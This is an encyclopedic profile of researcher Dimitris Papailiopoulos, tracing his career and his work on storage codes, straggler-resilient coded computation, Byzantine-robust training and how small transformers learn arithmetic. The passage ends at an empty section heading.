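# Dimitris Papailiopoulos: career and research from coding theory to language-model reasoning

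## Education, academic posts, honours and collaborators

Dimitris Papailiopoulos is an electrical engineer and machine-learning researcher. He is an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a principal researcher in the AI Frontiers lab at Microsoft Research. His early papers were about wireless signals and codes that protect stored data. As a postdoctoral researcher he turned to machine learning on large computer clusters, and since about 2022 he has mostly studied how language models learn arithmetic, run algorithms and reason.

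Few researchers have worked in all of these fields. In an interview with WNCG, the wireless research group at the University of Texas at Austin where he earned his doctorate, Papailiopoulos credited his success to "technical tools that are not traditionally used together" (*Alum Dimitris Papailiopoulos Joins UW-Madison Faculty*, 2016).

### Terms

A distributed system is a group of networked computers that together store one body of data or carry out one job. The computers have to exchange messages, and in a large group some will usually be slow or broken. Much of Papailiopoulos's work before 2022 concerns how to get correct results quickly despite these problems.

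The later work concerns language models. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Attention gives each position a weight that determines how much it affects what the model produces next. A token is the unit of text, such as a word piece or a digit, that a language model reads and writes. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are set during training, and researchers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters.

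A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked to multiply 27 by 14 might write 270 and 108 before it writes 378. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

### From Crete to Wisconsin

Papailiopoulos earned a five-year diploma in electrical and computer engineering in 2007 and a master's degree in 2009, both from the Technical University of Crete in Chania. According to his University of Wisconsin-Madison faculty profile, he then spent three and a half years as a graduate student at the University of Southern California (USC) before moving to UT Austin, where he completed his PhD in 2014 under Alex Dimakis.

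Papailiopoulos very probably followed his supervisor, Alex Dimakis, from Los Angeles to Texas. Dimakis, who works on codes for distributed storage, had been an assistant professor at USC since 2009, and UT Austin's *UT ECE Announces Dr. Alex Dimakis Will Join Faculty in 2013* gives 1 January 2013 as his starting date there. A stay of three and a half years at USC from autumn 2009 would have ended at about that time. The two were already writing together before the move, and *Interference Alignment as a Rank Constrained Rank Minimization* (Papailiopoulos and Dimakis, 2012) lists USC as their affiliation. Papailiopoulos's official biographies don't give a reason for the transfer, so the link rests on the dates.

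His dissertation, *Distributed large-scale data storage and processing* (Papailiopoulos, 2015), covered how to store very large data sets reliably, which clusters typically do by keeping full copies, and how to compute with them. He continued to work on the two subjects together for several years. He told WNCG that the general theme of his later research took shape in his last two years at Austin, when Dimakis had him work on storage, communication and data analysis at the same time.

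From 2014 to 2016 he was a postdoctoral researcher in the AMPLab and BLISS groups at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked with Ben Recht, a specialist in optimization, and Kannan Ramchandran, an information theorist. The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Dimitris Papailiopoulos*, a profile from his first years in Madison, describes the research programme he brought with him. Half of it was on "coordination-avoiding" algorithms, which let many processors train one model without constantly waiting for each other. The other half applied erasure codes to distributed computation. These codes add redundant blocks to data so that lost blocks can be recomputed from the rest.

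Papailiopoulos interviewed at Wisconsin in late February 2016, received an offer in March and started as an assistant professor in August. He told WNCG that he preferred a university to a company for the freedom to choose his own problems and hours, but that this freedom is of little use without discipline. In his advice to students, he put more weight on communication, collaboration and "a good taste for problems" than on mathematical skill.

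He was still an assistant professor in September 2021. The university has since promoted him, and he is now the Jay and Cynthia Ihlenfeld Associate Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering, with a courtesy appointment in computer science.

Microsoft Research's page *Dimitris Papailiopoulos* describes him as both a principal researcher in AI Frontiers and an associate professor at Wisconsin, but gives no starting date for the Microsoft post. The University of Wisconsin-Madison lists him as on leave from fall 2025 to spring 2026, and he says on his personal home page, also titled *Dimitris Papailiopoulos*, that he is spending his leave at Microsoft Research. He was therefore at Microsoft by the 2025–26 academic year, and possibly earlier.

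His status for autumn 2026 is unclear from public records, which show no announcement of a return to Madison, an extended leave or a resignation. Wisconsin lists master's and doctoral research courses under his name throughout the leave and into summer 2026, which suggests that he kept supervising students while working for Microsoft.

### The MLSys conference

In 2018 Papailiopoulos co-founded a conference, now called MLSys, for research that spans machine learning and computer systems, which include hardware, operating systems, databases and networks. A new way to train a neural network across a hundred machines, for example, belongs to both fields, and reviewers who know only one may not be able to judge all of it.

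People in both fields were debating the remedy shortly before the first meeting. The blogger ezyang (2017), in notes on a December 2017 panel, recorded one speaker's complaint that the fault-tolerance, database and operating-systems communities "don't read each other's stuff". The speaker proposed a conference in the middle, with a programme committee that had seen most of the good work in the area. The moderator wondered whether existing conferences could mix their committees instead. One panellist replied that he had seen many such experiments and that they can leave communities permanently fractured. Another partly disagreed, saying that machine-learning conferences had been friendly to systems papers and that ICML, one of the large ones, already had an area chair for systems.

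The founders chose to hold a separate conference. It first met, under the name SysML, at Stanford on 15 and 16 February 2018. According to the programme that MLSys published, the committee spent the first day discussing the future of the conference in private and opened only the second day to the public, with invited talks, contributed talks and posters. The conference sold out with 300 attendees, according to SIGARCH's *Call for Papers* (2018) for the three-day second edition. In the same call, the organisers planned to close the gap between the two fields by having experts from both sit on the committee and assess each paper from both sides.

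Papailiopoulos was programme co-chair of the MLSys conference, jointly in charge of selecting papers, in 2018 and, with Vivienne Sze, in 2020. The conference was previously called SysML but had changed its name by 2020 because of trademark concerns. He later joined its board, and MLSys (2023) lists both him and Dimakis as members. He also co-chaired the third Midwest Machine Learning Symposium in 2019.

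### Research honours

In 2015 he won his first major research prize, the IEEE Signal Processing Society's Young Author Best Paper Award, for work from his USC years. When UT Austin announced the prize, it named the winning paper as the one on interference alignment that he and Dimakis had published in 2012. The paper addresses the interference that arises in wireless communication when several transmitters share the same frequencies and each receiver picks up everyone else's signals along with its own. If the devices have several antennas, a signal also has a direction in a mathematical space. The transmitters can choose their signals so that the unwanted ones fall into as few directions as possible at each receiver, which leaves the remaining directions free of interference.

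Papailiopoulos and Dimakis turned this into a problem about the rank of matrices, which is the number of independent directions a matrix covers. They showed that maximizing the number of interference-free data streams through such a channel is equivalent to minimizing the rank of the interference while keeping the rank of the useful signal at its required value. This holds when the signals together span all the available dimensions.

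In 2019, Papailiopoulos received the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, a grant for promising young faculty members. His project was on robustness, the ability of a machine-learning system to give correct answers under imperfect conditions. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Papailiopoulos earns NSF CAREER Award* describes a two-part plan, the first part of which dealt with training. When hundreds of processors train a model in parallel, one or two may lag or crash, and their results go missing. Keeping many copies of every calculation would solve this but require far more computation, so Papailiopoulos proposed using the more efficient redundancy of coding theory: "Instead of encoding bits, we'll encode algorithmic outputs."

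The second part concerned models already in use, such as a self-driving car's vision system encountering a stop sign with a sticker on it. Nobody can add redundancy to what the camera sees. His idea was to include in a model's training data the kinds of image most likely to mislead it. The university's article called this the far more difficult task.

In 2020 he shared the joint paper award of the IEEE Communications Society and the IEEE Information Theory Society, two branches of the main professional body for electrical engineers. Daley (2020), in *Papailiopoulos, Lee win ComSoc/ITSoc outstanding paper award*, names the paper as "Speeding up distributed machine learning using codes", which applied codes to matrix multiplication and to shuffling data between machines. He wrote it with Kangwook Lee, Maximilian Lam, Ramtin Pedarsani and Ramchandran. Dimakis and Ramchandran had both received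 the award in 2012.

Sony gave him its Faculty Innovation Award three times. His employers list different years for the awards: the University of Wisconsin-Madison gives 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Microsoft Research gives 2018, 2019 and 2020. One could be listing the year of the award and the other the year of the funding, although neither says so. *Papailiopoulos receives Sony Faculty Innovation Award*, an undated notice from IFDS, a data-science institute in Madison, does not resolve the discrepancy, but it says that one of the awards was for distributed deep learning that needs less communication between machines and was worth roughly one year of funding for a student.

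Wisconsin also lists a 2012 Gerondelis Foundation fellowship, a 2020 Grainger Faculty Scholarship and a 2021 Vilas Associate Award, but does not say what work they recognised.

### Teaching honours

Papailiopoulos won three teaching prizes in his first five years at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They included the Benjamin Smith Reynolds Award for teaching engineers in 2019 and the Emil Steiger award, one of the university's 13 Distinguished Teaching Awards that year, in 2021. The university's *Papailiopoulos receives 2021 UW–Madison Distinguished Teaching Award* (2021) cites his new graduate course on large-scale machine learning and optimization, and his habit of contacting students who had done badly in an assessment to see how he could help.

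The third, also in 2021, was the Mac Van Valkenburg Early Career Teaching Award of the IEEE Education Society. Malecek (2021), in *Papailiopoulos receives prestigious IEEE teaching award*, reports that the society praised him for promoting active learning among his colleagues as well as in his own classes. The CAREER grant had included similar plans. He was designing an undergraduate course on probability and statistics for machine learning in which students would watch the lectures at home and solve problems together in class. He was also advising undergraduates who worked with a local charity, the Clean Lakes Alliance, on predicting algal blooms from the weather.

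### Collaborators

Almost all of Papailiopoulos's papers have several authors, and he has written with a few of the same people over many years. The most important of these is Kangwook Lee. They began to publish together in 2015, when Lee was one of Ramchandran's doctoral students at Berkeley, on the work that later won the joint IEEE award. Lee finished his PhD in 2016 and became a postdoctoral researcher at KAIST, a Korean university. By June 2020 he was also an assistant professor in Papailiopoulos's department at Madison, and the two resumed working together, first on distributed training and then on language models.

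From 2022 Lee also ran the AI division of KRAFTON, the South Korean publisher of the PUBG games. In February 2026 KRAFTON appointed him Chief AI Officer and said he had given up his tenured university post to work for the company full time.

The table shows when other frequent co-authors wrote with Papailiopoulos. The years come from the page *Dimitris S. Papailiopoulos* on dblp, a computer science bibliography, and run to mid-2024.

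| Co-author | Joint papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Dimakis | by 2011 to 2016, and 2019 | Storage codes, wireless interference, data analysis, machine-learning systems |
| Kannan Ramchandran | 2015–2018 | Coded computation, parallel training |
| Ben Recht | 2015–2017 | Parallel algorithms that avoid coordination |
| Zachary Charles | 2017–2019 | Codes for distributed training, theory of learning |
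| Hongyi Wang | 2018–2023 | Distributed training with faults or limited communication |
| Shashank Rajput | 2019–2023 | Training theory, pruning of networks, transformers |
| Kartik Sreenivasan | 2020–2023 | Pruning, attacks on shared training, arithmetic |
| Robert Nowak | 2022–2023 | Neural network training, looped transformers |
| Angeliki Giannou | 2023–2024 | Transformers as executors of algorithms |
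| Jason D. Lee | 2023–2024 | Arithmetic and algorithms in transformers |

Dimakis and the two Berkeley mentors stopped being regular co-authors within a few years of Papailiopoulos's arrival in Madison. Wang, Rajput and Sreenivasan belong to the group that formed around him there, and the last two worked with him both before and after he turned to transformers. Nowak, a colleague at Madison, and Jason Lee, a theorist of deep learning, joined him around the time of that change. Samet Oymak wrote with Papailiopoulos and the Berkeley group in 2015 on sorting the points of very large graphs into clusters, and wrote with him again in 2023 on how transformers learn from examples in their input.

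## Coding theory for data storage and distributed machine learning

### The repair problem

Machines in a large storage cluster fail every day, so the cluster has to hold redundant data. The simplest method is to keep three copies of every block, an overhead of 200%. When Papailiopoulos was a doctoral student, Facebook and other companies were moving rarely read files to Reed–Solomon codes, a family of erasure codes that dates from 1960. Facebook's code computed four redundant blocks, called parity blocks, from every ten data blocks. Any ten of the fourteen are enough to recompute the rest, so the file survives any four losses with an overhead of 40%.

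With these codes, rebuilding one lost block means reading ten others and sending them over the network, because each parity block depends on all ten data blocks. With full copies, the system would read only one. Papailiopoulos worked on this problem with Dimakis and engineers at Facebook. *XORing Elephants* (Sathiamoorthy, Dimakis and colleagues, 2013) describes a Facebook cluster of 3,000 machines, each holding about 15 terabytes, where 20 or more machines often failed in a day. Only 8% of the data used a Reed–Solomon code, but repairs already made up an estimated 10–20% of network traffic. The team estimated that coding half the data would saturate the network.

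### Locally repairable codes

A locally repairable code adds parity blocks that each depend on only a few other blocks. Its locality, r, is the number of other blocks needed to rebuild any single lost block. Its minimum distance, d, is the smallest number of losses that can make the file unrecoverable. Facebook's Reed–Solomon code has a locality of 10 and a minimum distance of 5. Ideally r would be small and d large, but lowering r limits how large d can be.

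Gopalan, Huang and colleagues (2011), in *On the Locality of Codeword Symbols*, worked out this trade-off for linear codes, in which every block is a weighted sum of data blocks. Papailiopoulos and Dimakis (2012), in *Locally Repairable Codes*, proved that nonlinear codes cannot escape it either. If a code turns k data blocks into n blocks of the same size, then

d ≤ n − k − ⌈k/r⌉ + 2

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. When r equals k, the limit is n − k + 1, which is the distance of a Reed–Solomon code.

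The proof depends on how many blocks a person could hold and still be unable to recover the file. A block and the r others that determine it form a group of r + 1 blocks with at most r blocks' worth of information. If k = 10, r = 5 and n = 16, one complete group has six blocks but at most five blocks' worth of information. Adding four other blocks brings the total information to at most nine blocks' worth, which is not enough to recover a ten-block file. Losing the remaining six blocks can therefore make the file unrecoverable, so d is at most 6.

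Papailiopoulos and Dimakis also showed that codes reaching the limit exist whenever r + 1 divides n. For some cases, they built codes that keep the distance n − k + 1 of a Reed–Solomon code but make every block larger by a fraction 1/r.

### The test with Facebook

The code in *XORing Elephants* adds two local parities to Facebook's ten data blocks and four parities. The first is the XOR of data blocks 1 to 5, and the second is that of blocks 6 to 10. XOR works bit by bit and gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. If block 3 is lost, XORing blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5 with the first local parity restores it.

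The four Reed–Solomon parities also need a local parity, but the system does not have to store it. The team showed that the three local parities XOR to zero, so the two stored ones determine the third. The system can therefore repair any single lost block by reading five others. The code stores 16 blocks where Facebook had stored 14, an increase of 14%. When a group loses several blocks at once, the system uses ordinary Reed–Solomon decoding instead.

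The two additional blocks do not increase the minimum distance, which stays at 5. The general formula would allow a distance of 6, but r + 1, which is also 6 here, does not divide the code length, 16. Sathiamoorthy and colleagues proved that 5 is the best possible for a code of this length and locality.

They built the code into Hadoop, open-source software for storing and processing data on clusters, and compared it with the Reed–Solomon version on rented Amazon machines. Each version ran on its own cluster with 50 storage machines, and they shut machines down in eight rounds. Repairs with the new code read 41–52% as much data, an average of 5.8 blocks for each lost block instead of 11.5. Network traffic fell by about the same proportion, and repairs finished 25–45% sooner.

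In a smaller experiment on a 35-machine Facebook test cluster, repairs also read less data, 0.58 gigabytes per lost block instead of 1.32. This evidence is weaker because the team shut down one machine per run and could not measure network traffic. Most of the files were also too short to fill a group of ten blocks, which raised the extra storage to 27%.

Faster repair also leaves less time for further failures. In the team's model, the average time before any data loss was about 37 times longer than with the Reed–Solomon code. The model assumes that machines fail independently, which is optimistic for machines that share power or network equipment.

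Several groups developed codes of this kind at about the same time. Microsoft used its own version in its cloud storage service, as Huang, Simitci and colleagues (2012) described in *Erasure Coding in Windows azure storage*. Silas and Clausen (2023) wrote in a Google paper, *Practical Design Considerations for Wide Locally Recoverable Codes (LRCs)*, that such codes had "deservedly gained central importance" in large-scale storage. Engineers have since turned to "wide" versions, which spread a file over many more blocks to save space. *New Wide Locally Recoverable Codes with Unified Locality* (2025) identifies inefficiencies in the wide codes at Google and Microsoft and proposes a design that recovered data 90% faster than Google's in tests.

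### From storing data to computing on it

After his doctorate, Papailiopoulos and his colleagues at Berkeley applied erasure codes to calculations. A job spread over many machines usually has to wait for all of them, so one slow machine, called a straggler, can delay the result. *Speeding Up Distributed Machine Learning Using Codes* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2015) treated a straggler's answer like a lost block of data that the other machines' answers can replace.

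Suppose the job is to multiply a large matrix A by another matrix, X. A master machine splits A by rows into two halves, A1 and A2. One worker stores A1, another stores A2, and a third stores the sum A1 + A2. Each worker multiplies its matrix by X, and the master can recover AX from any two of the results. If the second worker is slow, the master subtracts A1X from (A1 + A2)X to get A2X.

For example, let A1 be the row (1, 2), A2 the row (3, 4) and X the column (5, 6). The first worker returns 17 and the third returns 56. The difference is 39, which is the answer the second worker would have given. The drawback is that each worker does half of the job instead of the third it would do in an ordinary three-way split.

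With n workers, the master can choose a code for which any k answers are enough. A smaller k tolerates more stragglers, but each worker then has to do a larger share, 1/k, of the job. To find the best balance, Lee and colleagues assumed that one machine working alone would need one unit of time plus a random delay. The delay follows an exponential distribution with rate μ, so it averages 1/μ. A worker with 1/k of the job takes 1/k of the total time. The expected time until k workers have answered is then

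(1/k) × (1 + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₖ)/μ)

where Hₙ is the n-th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The difference of harmonic numbers is a sum of waiting times. With μ = 1 and the job not yet divided, the average wait for the first of n random delays to end is 1/n. The next wait averages 1/(n − 1), and so on until k delays have ended.

Lee and colleagues then approximated the harmonic numbers with logarithms for large clusters. The table uses the exact formula, with ten workers and μ = 1.

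| Answers needed (k) | Expected time | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.393 | none |
| 9 | 0.325 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.304 | 25% |
| 7 | 0.299 | 43% |
| 6 | 0.308 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.329 | 100% |

Waiting for eight answers instead of ten cuts the expected time by 23%. Waiting for only seven saves hardly any more time but needs much more computation. If the ten workers instead run five tasks in pairs, the same model gives an expected time of 0.428, which is slower than using no redundancy. In large clusters, the best code's speedup over an uncoded job grows with the logarithm of the number of workers.

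The formula assumes identical workers whose delays are independent and proportional to the size of the task. It also leaves out the time the master takes to encode the matrix and decode their results.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's cloud with 25 workers, needing results from 23 of them. On the least reliable type of machine, coding cut the average running time by about 40% compared with the best of three uncoded methods. On more reliable machines, it did worse in one comparison than an uncoded method that sent less data to the workers.

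The paper also used sums to reduce communication. Many training methods reshuffle the data among workers between passes. If one worker has A2 and needs A3, and another has A3 and needs A2, the master can broadcast A2 + A3 once. Each worker then subtracts the block it already has. With 50 workers that can each store a tenth of the data, this would reduce traffic by more than 81%, provided that a broadcast adds no more traffic than a message to one worker.

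### The difficulty with neural networks

The subtraction trick depends on linearity, which means that multiplying a sum gives the sum of the products. Neural networks alternate matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps, and a common one replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to 3 and −2 separately, this step gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum, it gives 1. So if a worker runs a network on the sum of two inputs, the master generally cannot subtract one input's answer from the result to get the other's.

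Later researchers got around this by accepting approximate answers. *Parity Models* (2019) trains an extra network for the redundant machine. This network receives a combination of several inputs and learns to produce an output that can be used to reconstruct a missing prediction with simple arithmetic.

Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, avoid the additional training. Their master machine fits a smooth curve close to the inputs and gives each worker a different point on it. The workers run the network on their points. The master then fits a second curve to the answers that arrive in time and uses it to estimate the network's outputs for the original inputs. The estimates improve as more workers answer. With at most S stragglers among N workers, the average squared error shrinks at least as fast as (S/N)³ under standard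 conditions. The method worked on networks as complex as Vision Transformers, which process images. *Manifold-Aware General Coded Computing for Straggler-Resilient Distributed Computing* (2026) argues that the design of the first curve should take the structure of the data into account.

Stragglers are still a problem, but often for reasons that the 2015 model leaves out. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 language-model training jobs at ByteDance. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Most of the delays were persistent, and many came from dividing the work unevenly, such as giving some machines longer texts than others. Dividing the work better addresses that imbalance more directly than adding redundancy. Lin and colleagues also note that backup workers suit jobs whose machines rarely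 synchronise, whereas machines training a language model do so constantly.

### DRACO and faulty machines

Codes can exactly protect one step of training a network, the addition of gradients, because that step is linear. Each machine computes a gradient, which indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error on its share of the data. A central server then adds the gradients, and it needs only their sum, however complicated the network is.

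At Madison, Papailiopoulos and his group used coding theory to handle machines that return wrong gradients because of a fault or an attack. These are harder to handle than stragglers, because the server does not know which answers to ignore, and a single bad machine can ruin the training. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved that recovering the exact sum of the gradients despite s bad machines requires at least 2s + 1 copies of every gradient.

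Their simplest scheme reaches this minimum by majority vote. With 15 machines, one of which may be bad, the server forms five groups of three. The machines in each group compute the same gradients, and the server accepts the result that at least two of them return. It then adds the five accepted results. A second scheme gives the machines overlapping sets of gradients and uses a Fourier transform to locate the false results. Both schemes produce a final model identical to one trained without any bad machines.

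The main alternative was the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients received. It can tolerate a larger share of bad machines but is slow to compute. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 45 machines, with up to five sending false gradients. When they trained an image classifier under one kind of attack, DRACO reached 88% accuracy 3.3 to 5.5 times as fast as the median method, which never reached 90%.

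The redundancy still adds a lot of computation. On a larger network with five bad machines, gradient computation rose from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds per training step. Including communication and decoding, a step took about 68 seconds, compared with 30 for unprotected training and 254 for the median. DRACO is therefore most useful when a cluster has only a few bad machines. Chen and colleagues suggested that recovering the sum only approximately might reduce the overhead.

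### When gradient compression pays off

Sending gradients takes time too, since each one can contain as many numbers as the model has parameters. Papailiopoulos's group developed ways to compress them. *ATOMO* (Wang, Sievert and colleagues, 2018) splits a gradient into simple components and sends a random selection. It sets the selection probabilities so that the result is correct on average and varies as little as possible. *Accordion* (2020) switches between light and heavy compression during training. It reduced communication by a factor of 3.7 without loss of accuracy.

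The group then tested whether compression made training faster in practice. *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared three popular compression methods from other groups with well-optimised ordinary training, on up to 96 graphics processors. Compression was faster in only 6 of more than 200 setups.

One reason is that much of the communication in ordinary training already happens during computation. The machines send the gradients of a network's last layers while they are still computing those of the earlier layers. Compression uses the same processors as the gradient computation, so running them at the same time slows both down. Compression itself also takes time. For one image network, compressing and decompressing with PowerSGD, a leading method, took at least 45 milliseconds, while computing the gradients took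 about 122 milliseconds.

Many compression methods also don't work with all-reduce, an efficient procedure in which machines pass partial sums to one another. Instead, they must collect each machine's compressed gradient separately, which takes longer as the cluster grows. In one test with 96 processors, a training step took 262 milliseconds without compression and 1,042 with signSGD, which sends only the sign of each number. Agarwal and colleagues listed ATOMO among the methods with this weakness but did not time it.

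Compression did help on slow networks, below about 8 gigabits per second, and when each processor handled few examples at a time. With 16 examples per processor, PowerSGD sped up the training of one neural network by 42.5%, but with 64 it was 6.3% slower than ordinary training. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that fourfold compression, far less than most methods offer, would usually be enough in a data centre. They advised designers to reduce the computation that compression requires instead of compressing more.

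Their comparison favored compression because it measured the time per step and ignored any loss of accuracy. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) proposes a stricter test, which measures how long a model takes to reach a target accuracy and compares that with training that sends uncompressed 16-bit numbers. Many earlier studies used a 32-bit baseline, which sends twice as much data and is therefore easier to beat. The paper also improves examples of the three main types of compression, so it attributes the poor results partly to design.

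## How transformers learn arithmetic and run algorithms

Judging by his publications, Papailiopoulos turned to language models in mid-2022. dblp lists a preprint from May on matching words across languages with a model trained on images and text, and another from June on using language models for tasks that involve no language. By January 2023 he and his co-authors were studying how transformers run algorithms. The change was gradual, as he was still publishing on more efficient training methods that year. He is not known to have publicly explained why he changed focus.

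### Language models as general learners

The June paper, *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a language model could learn from ordinary tables of data without any change to its design. The method turns each row of a table into a sentence. For a data set of iris flowers, the sentence gives the length and width of the sepals and petals and ends with the species. The team fine-tuned the language models GPT-J and GPT-3 on such sentences. To classify a new flower, they gave the model the sentence without the species and let the model fill it in.

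This worked well when there were few possible answers. On images of handwritten digits, GPT-3 reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for a support vector machine, a standard classification method. But on one data set with 100 classes, GPT-3 scored 59% and the support vector machine scored 82%. The models were also weaker at predicting numbers from many inputs. Dinh and colleagues pointed out that the training objective compares tokens and does not measure how close a predicted number is to the right one. Outside the range of the training data, the models tended to repeat values from that data.

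### A transformer as a computer

LIFT tested what existing models could learn. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) instead examined what a transformer can compute if someone sets its parameters by hand and feeds its output back in as the next input.

The input is a grid of numbers divided into the program's commands, a memory and a scratchpad for the current calculation. Every column also has a code for its position, which serves as an address. On each pass through the network, the transformer finds the current command, copies the data it needs from memory to the scratchpad, does the calculation and writes the result back. It then moves to the next command or jumps to another one. Attention can do the copying because a position can put almost all its weight on a single address.

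The simplest version has only one instruction, called SUBLEQ. It subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to command C; otherwise it continues with the next command. SUBLEQ alone is enough to build a general-purpose computer. To add 3 to 5, for example, a program can subtract 3 from a cell that holds 0 to get −3, then subtract −3 from 5 to get 8.

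Giannou and colleagues built this machine with nine transformer layers. A more flexible version, which can apply other functions instead of subtraction, needs up to 13 layers to invert matrices or train a small neural network. A longer program needs more passes through the loop but no more layers. Earlier proofs had shown that transformers can imitate any computer, but most assumed unlimited numerical precision and gave little guidance on building a transformer for a particular task.

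The result proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Giannou and colleagues cautioned that their construction "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a looped 23-layer network can do the same job without attention.

### Teaching addition

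The group's next experiments tested whether training can find an algorithm. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. The model read and wrote one character at a time and was trained only on addition examples.

A language model writes from left to right, which is awkward for addition. It has to start with the leading digit of the sum, which can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 132 + 367 is 499 and 133 + 367 is 500, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the sum.

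Lee and colleagues reversed the answer, writing 495 as 594, so the model can add the way people do on paper. It adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1; adds 2, 6 and the carry to get 9; and adds 1 and 3 to get 4. Each new digit depends on only two input digits and a carry.

They also tried two formats with intermediate steps. The simplified scratchpad records each digit of the sum and each carry, while the detailed one writes out every step in full.

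| Format | Output for 128 + 367 | Tokens per example | Examples needed for 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | 13 | not reached with 10,000 |
| Reversed | 594 | 15 | over 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | digits and carries, then 495 | 64 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | full working, then 495 | 281 | 1,000 |

With the plain format, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%. The detailed scratchpad needed the fewest examples, but each was so long that the reversed format needed the fewest tokens overall. Random three-digit problems include very few short numbers, and accuracy improved when the team balanced the training examples by number of digits and carries.

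In another test, they replaced the digits and carries in the simplified scratchpad with random ones but kept the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy. A correct answer after written steps therefore does not prove that the model used them.

#### Why accuracy rose abruptly

With reversed answers, the model went from failing at addition to almost perfect accuracy between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Lee and colleagues explained this with matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from a few known entries.

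In an addition table, the entry in row i and column j is i + j. The table is the sum of two simpler ones, one containing only the row numbers and the other only the column numbers. Each has rank 1, so the addition table has rank 2, using the same measure of independent directions as Papailiopoulos's early work on wireless interference. In matrix notation,

M = N1ᵀ + 1Nᵀ

where N is the column of numbers from 1 to n and **1** is a column of ones.

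In a table of such low rank, the known entries can determine missing ones. For example, eight entries in a 3-by-3 block of the addition table can determine the ninth. Each new entry can then help to fill in others, so a small increase in the known entries can suddenly make the whole table recoverable. The number of known entries required grows roughly in proportion to n, although an n-by-n table has n² entries. For a 100-by-100 table, a standard completion algorithm and the small transformer both began to succeed at about 1,500 examples.

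Despite this similarity, matrix completion and the transformer may work differently. Matrix completion cannot recover a row with no known entries, but the transformer could add numbers that were absent from its training data. When the team left out 500 numbers, the model trained on reversed answers still added them perfectly. When they removed the digit 5 from the units position, it correctly answered only 66% of the problems with a 5 there.

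#### Longer numbers

The model did not learn a general method for addition. After training on one-digit and three-digit numbers, it failed on two-digit and four-digit ones. A model trained on plain sums of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers.

Detailed working did not help models add numbers longer than those in their training data. When Lee and colleagues asked a model trained on three-digit sums for 8465 + 3541, it dropped a digit from each number and answered 1197 instead of 12006. Even when they gave it all the correct steps and it only had to copy the result, it wrote 1206. They concluded that the model had learned a mapping for the lengths it was trained on instead of a flexible algorithm.

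### Self-improvement on longer problems

In 2025 the group found a way to reach much greater lengths. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used the fact that a trained model can sometimes solve problems slightly harder than those it has seen. Their procedure for reversed addition was:

1. Train a model on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits.
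2. Have it answer 50,000 sums with 17 digits.
3. Add these answers to the training data as if they were correct, and train the model further.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although it had been given correct answers only for the shorter initial sums. It also went from copying and reversing strings of 10 characters to strings of more than 120, without any check on its answers.

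Harder tasks needed filters to remove bad answers. For addition in the normal order, training without a filter collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers were often missing digits, so the team discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a model that started from sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. Lee and colleagues noted that Zhang and Parkes had used a related method in 2023 to go from 6 digits to 24.

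For multiplication, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. This vote raised the accuracy of the new training data from 31% to 93.3% when the models moved from 5-by-5-digit to 5-by-6-digit problems. Without filters, accuracy on 6-by-6 problems was 13.7% after seven rounds. With both filters it was almost perfect, and further rounds extended this to 9-by-9. With voting, models also progressed from mazes with 9-step paths to mazes with 30-step paths, and voting worked about as well as a program that checked the moves.

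The main danger is what the team called an error avalanche, in which wrong answers at one length make the model worse at the next, where it produces more wrong answers. To measure this, they added false answers at different stages of training. The model withstood errors up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more damage than random numbers. The model also memorised its earlier mistakes instead of correcting them, but it could still go on to longer problems if the mistakes were few enough.

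The method needs no correct answers to the harder problems, but someone must supply those problems in order of difficulty. Addition problems are easy to order this way, but it is much less clear how to order mathematical proofs or ordinary language tasks. The model must also solve at least some of the first problems beyond its training data, which it failed to do for multiplication without intermediate steps. A faster schedule reached 10-by-10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but Lee and colleagues chose its problem sizes by checking accuracy against the true answers, which would not normally be available.

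A model can also learn to handle longer problems from a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reversed addition up to 16 digits together with two simpler tasks up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where carries occur. The model could then often do full addition beyond 16 digits, in some runs up to the lengths it could handle on the simpler tasks. A task that only copied the first number did not help, so longer examples alone were not enough. The results varied considerably with the random starting point.

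### What small models reveal about large ones

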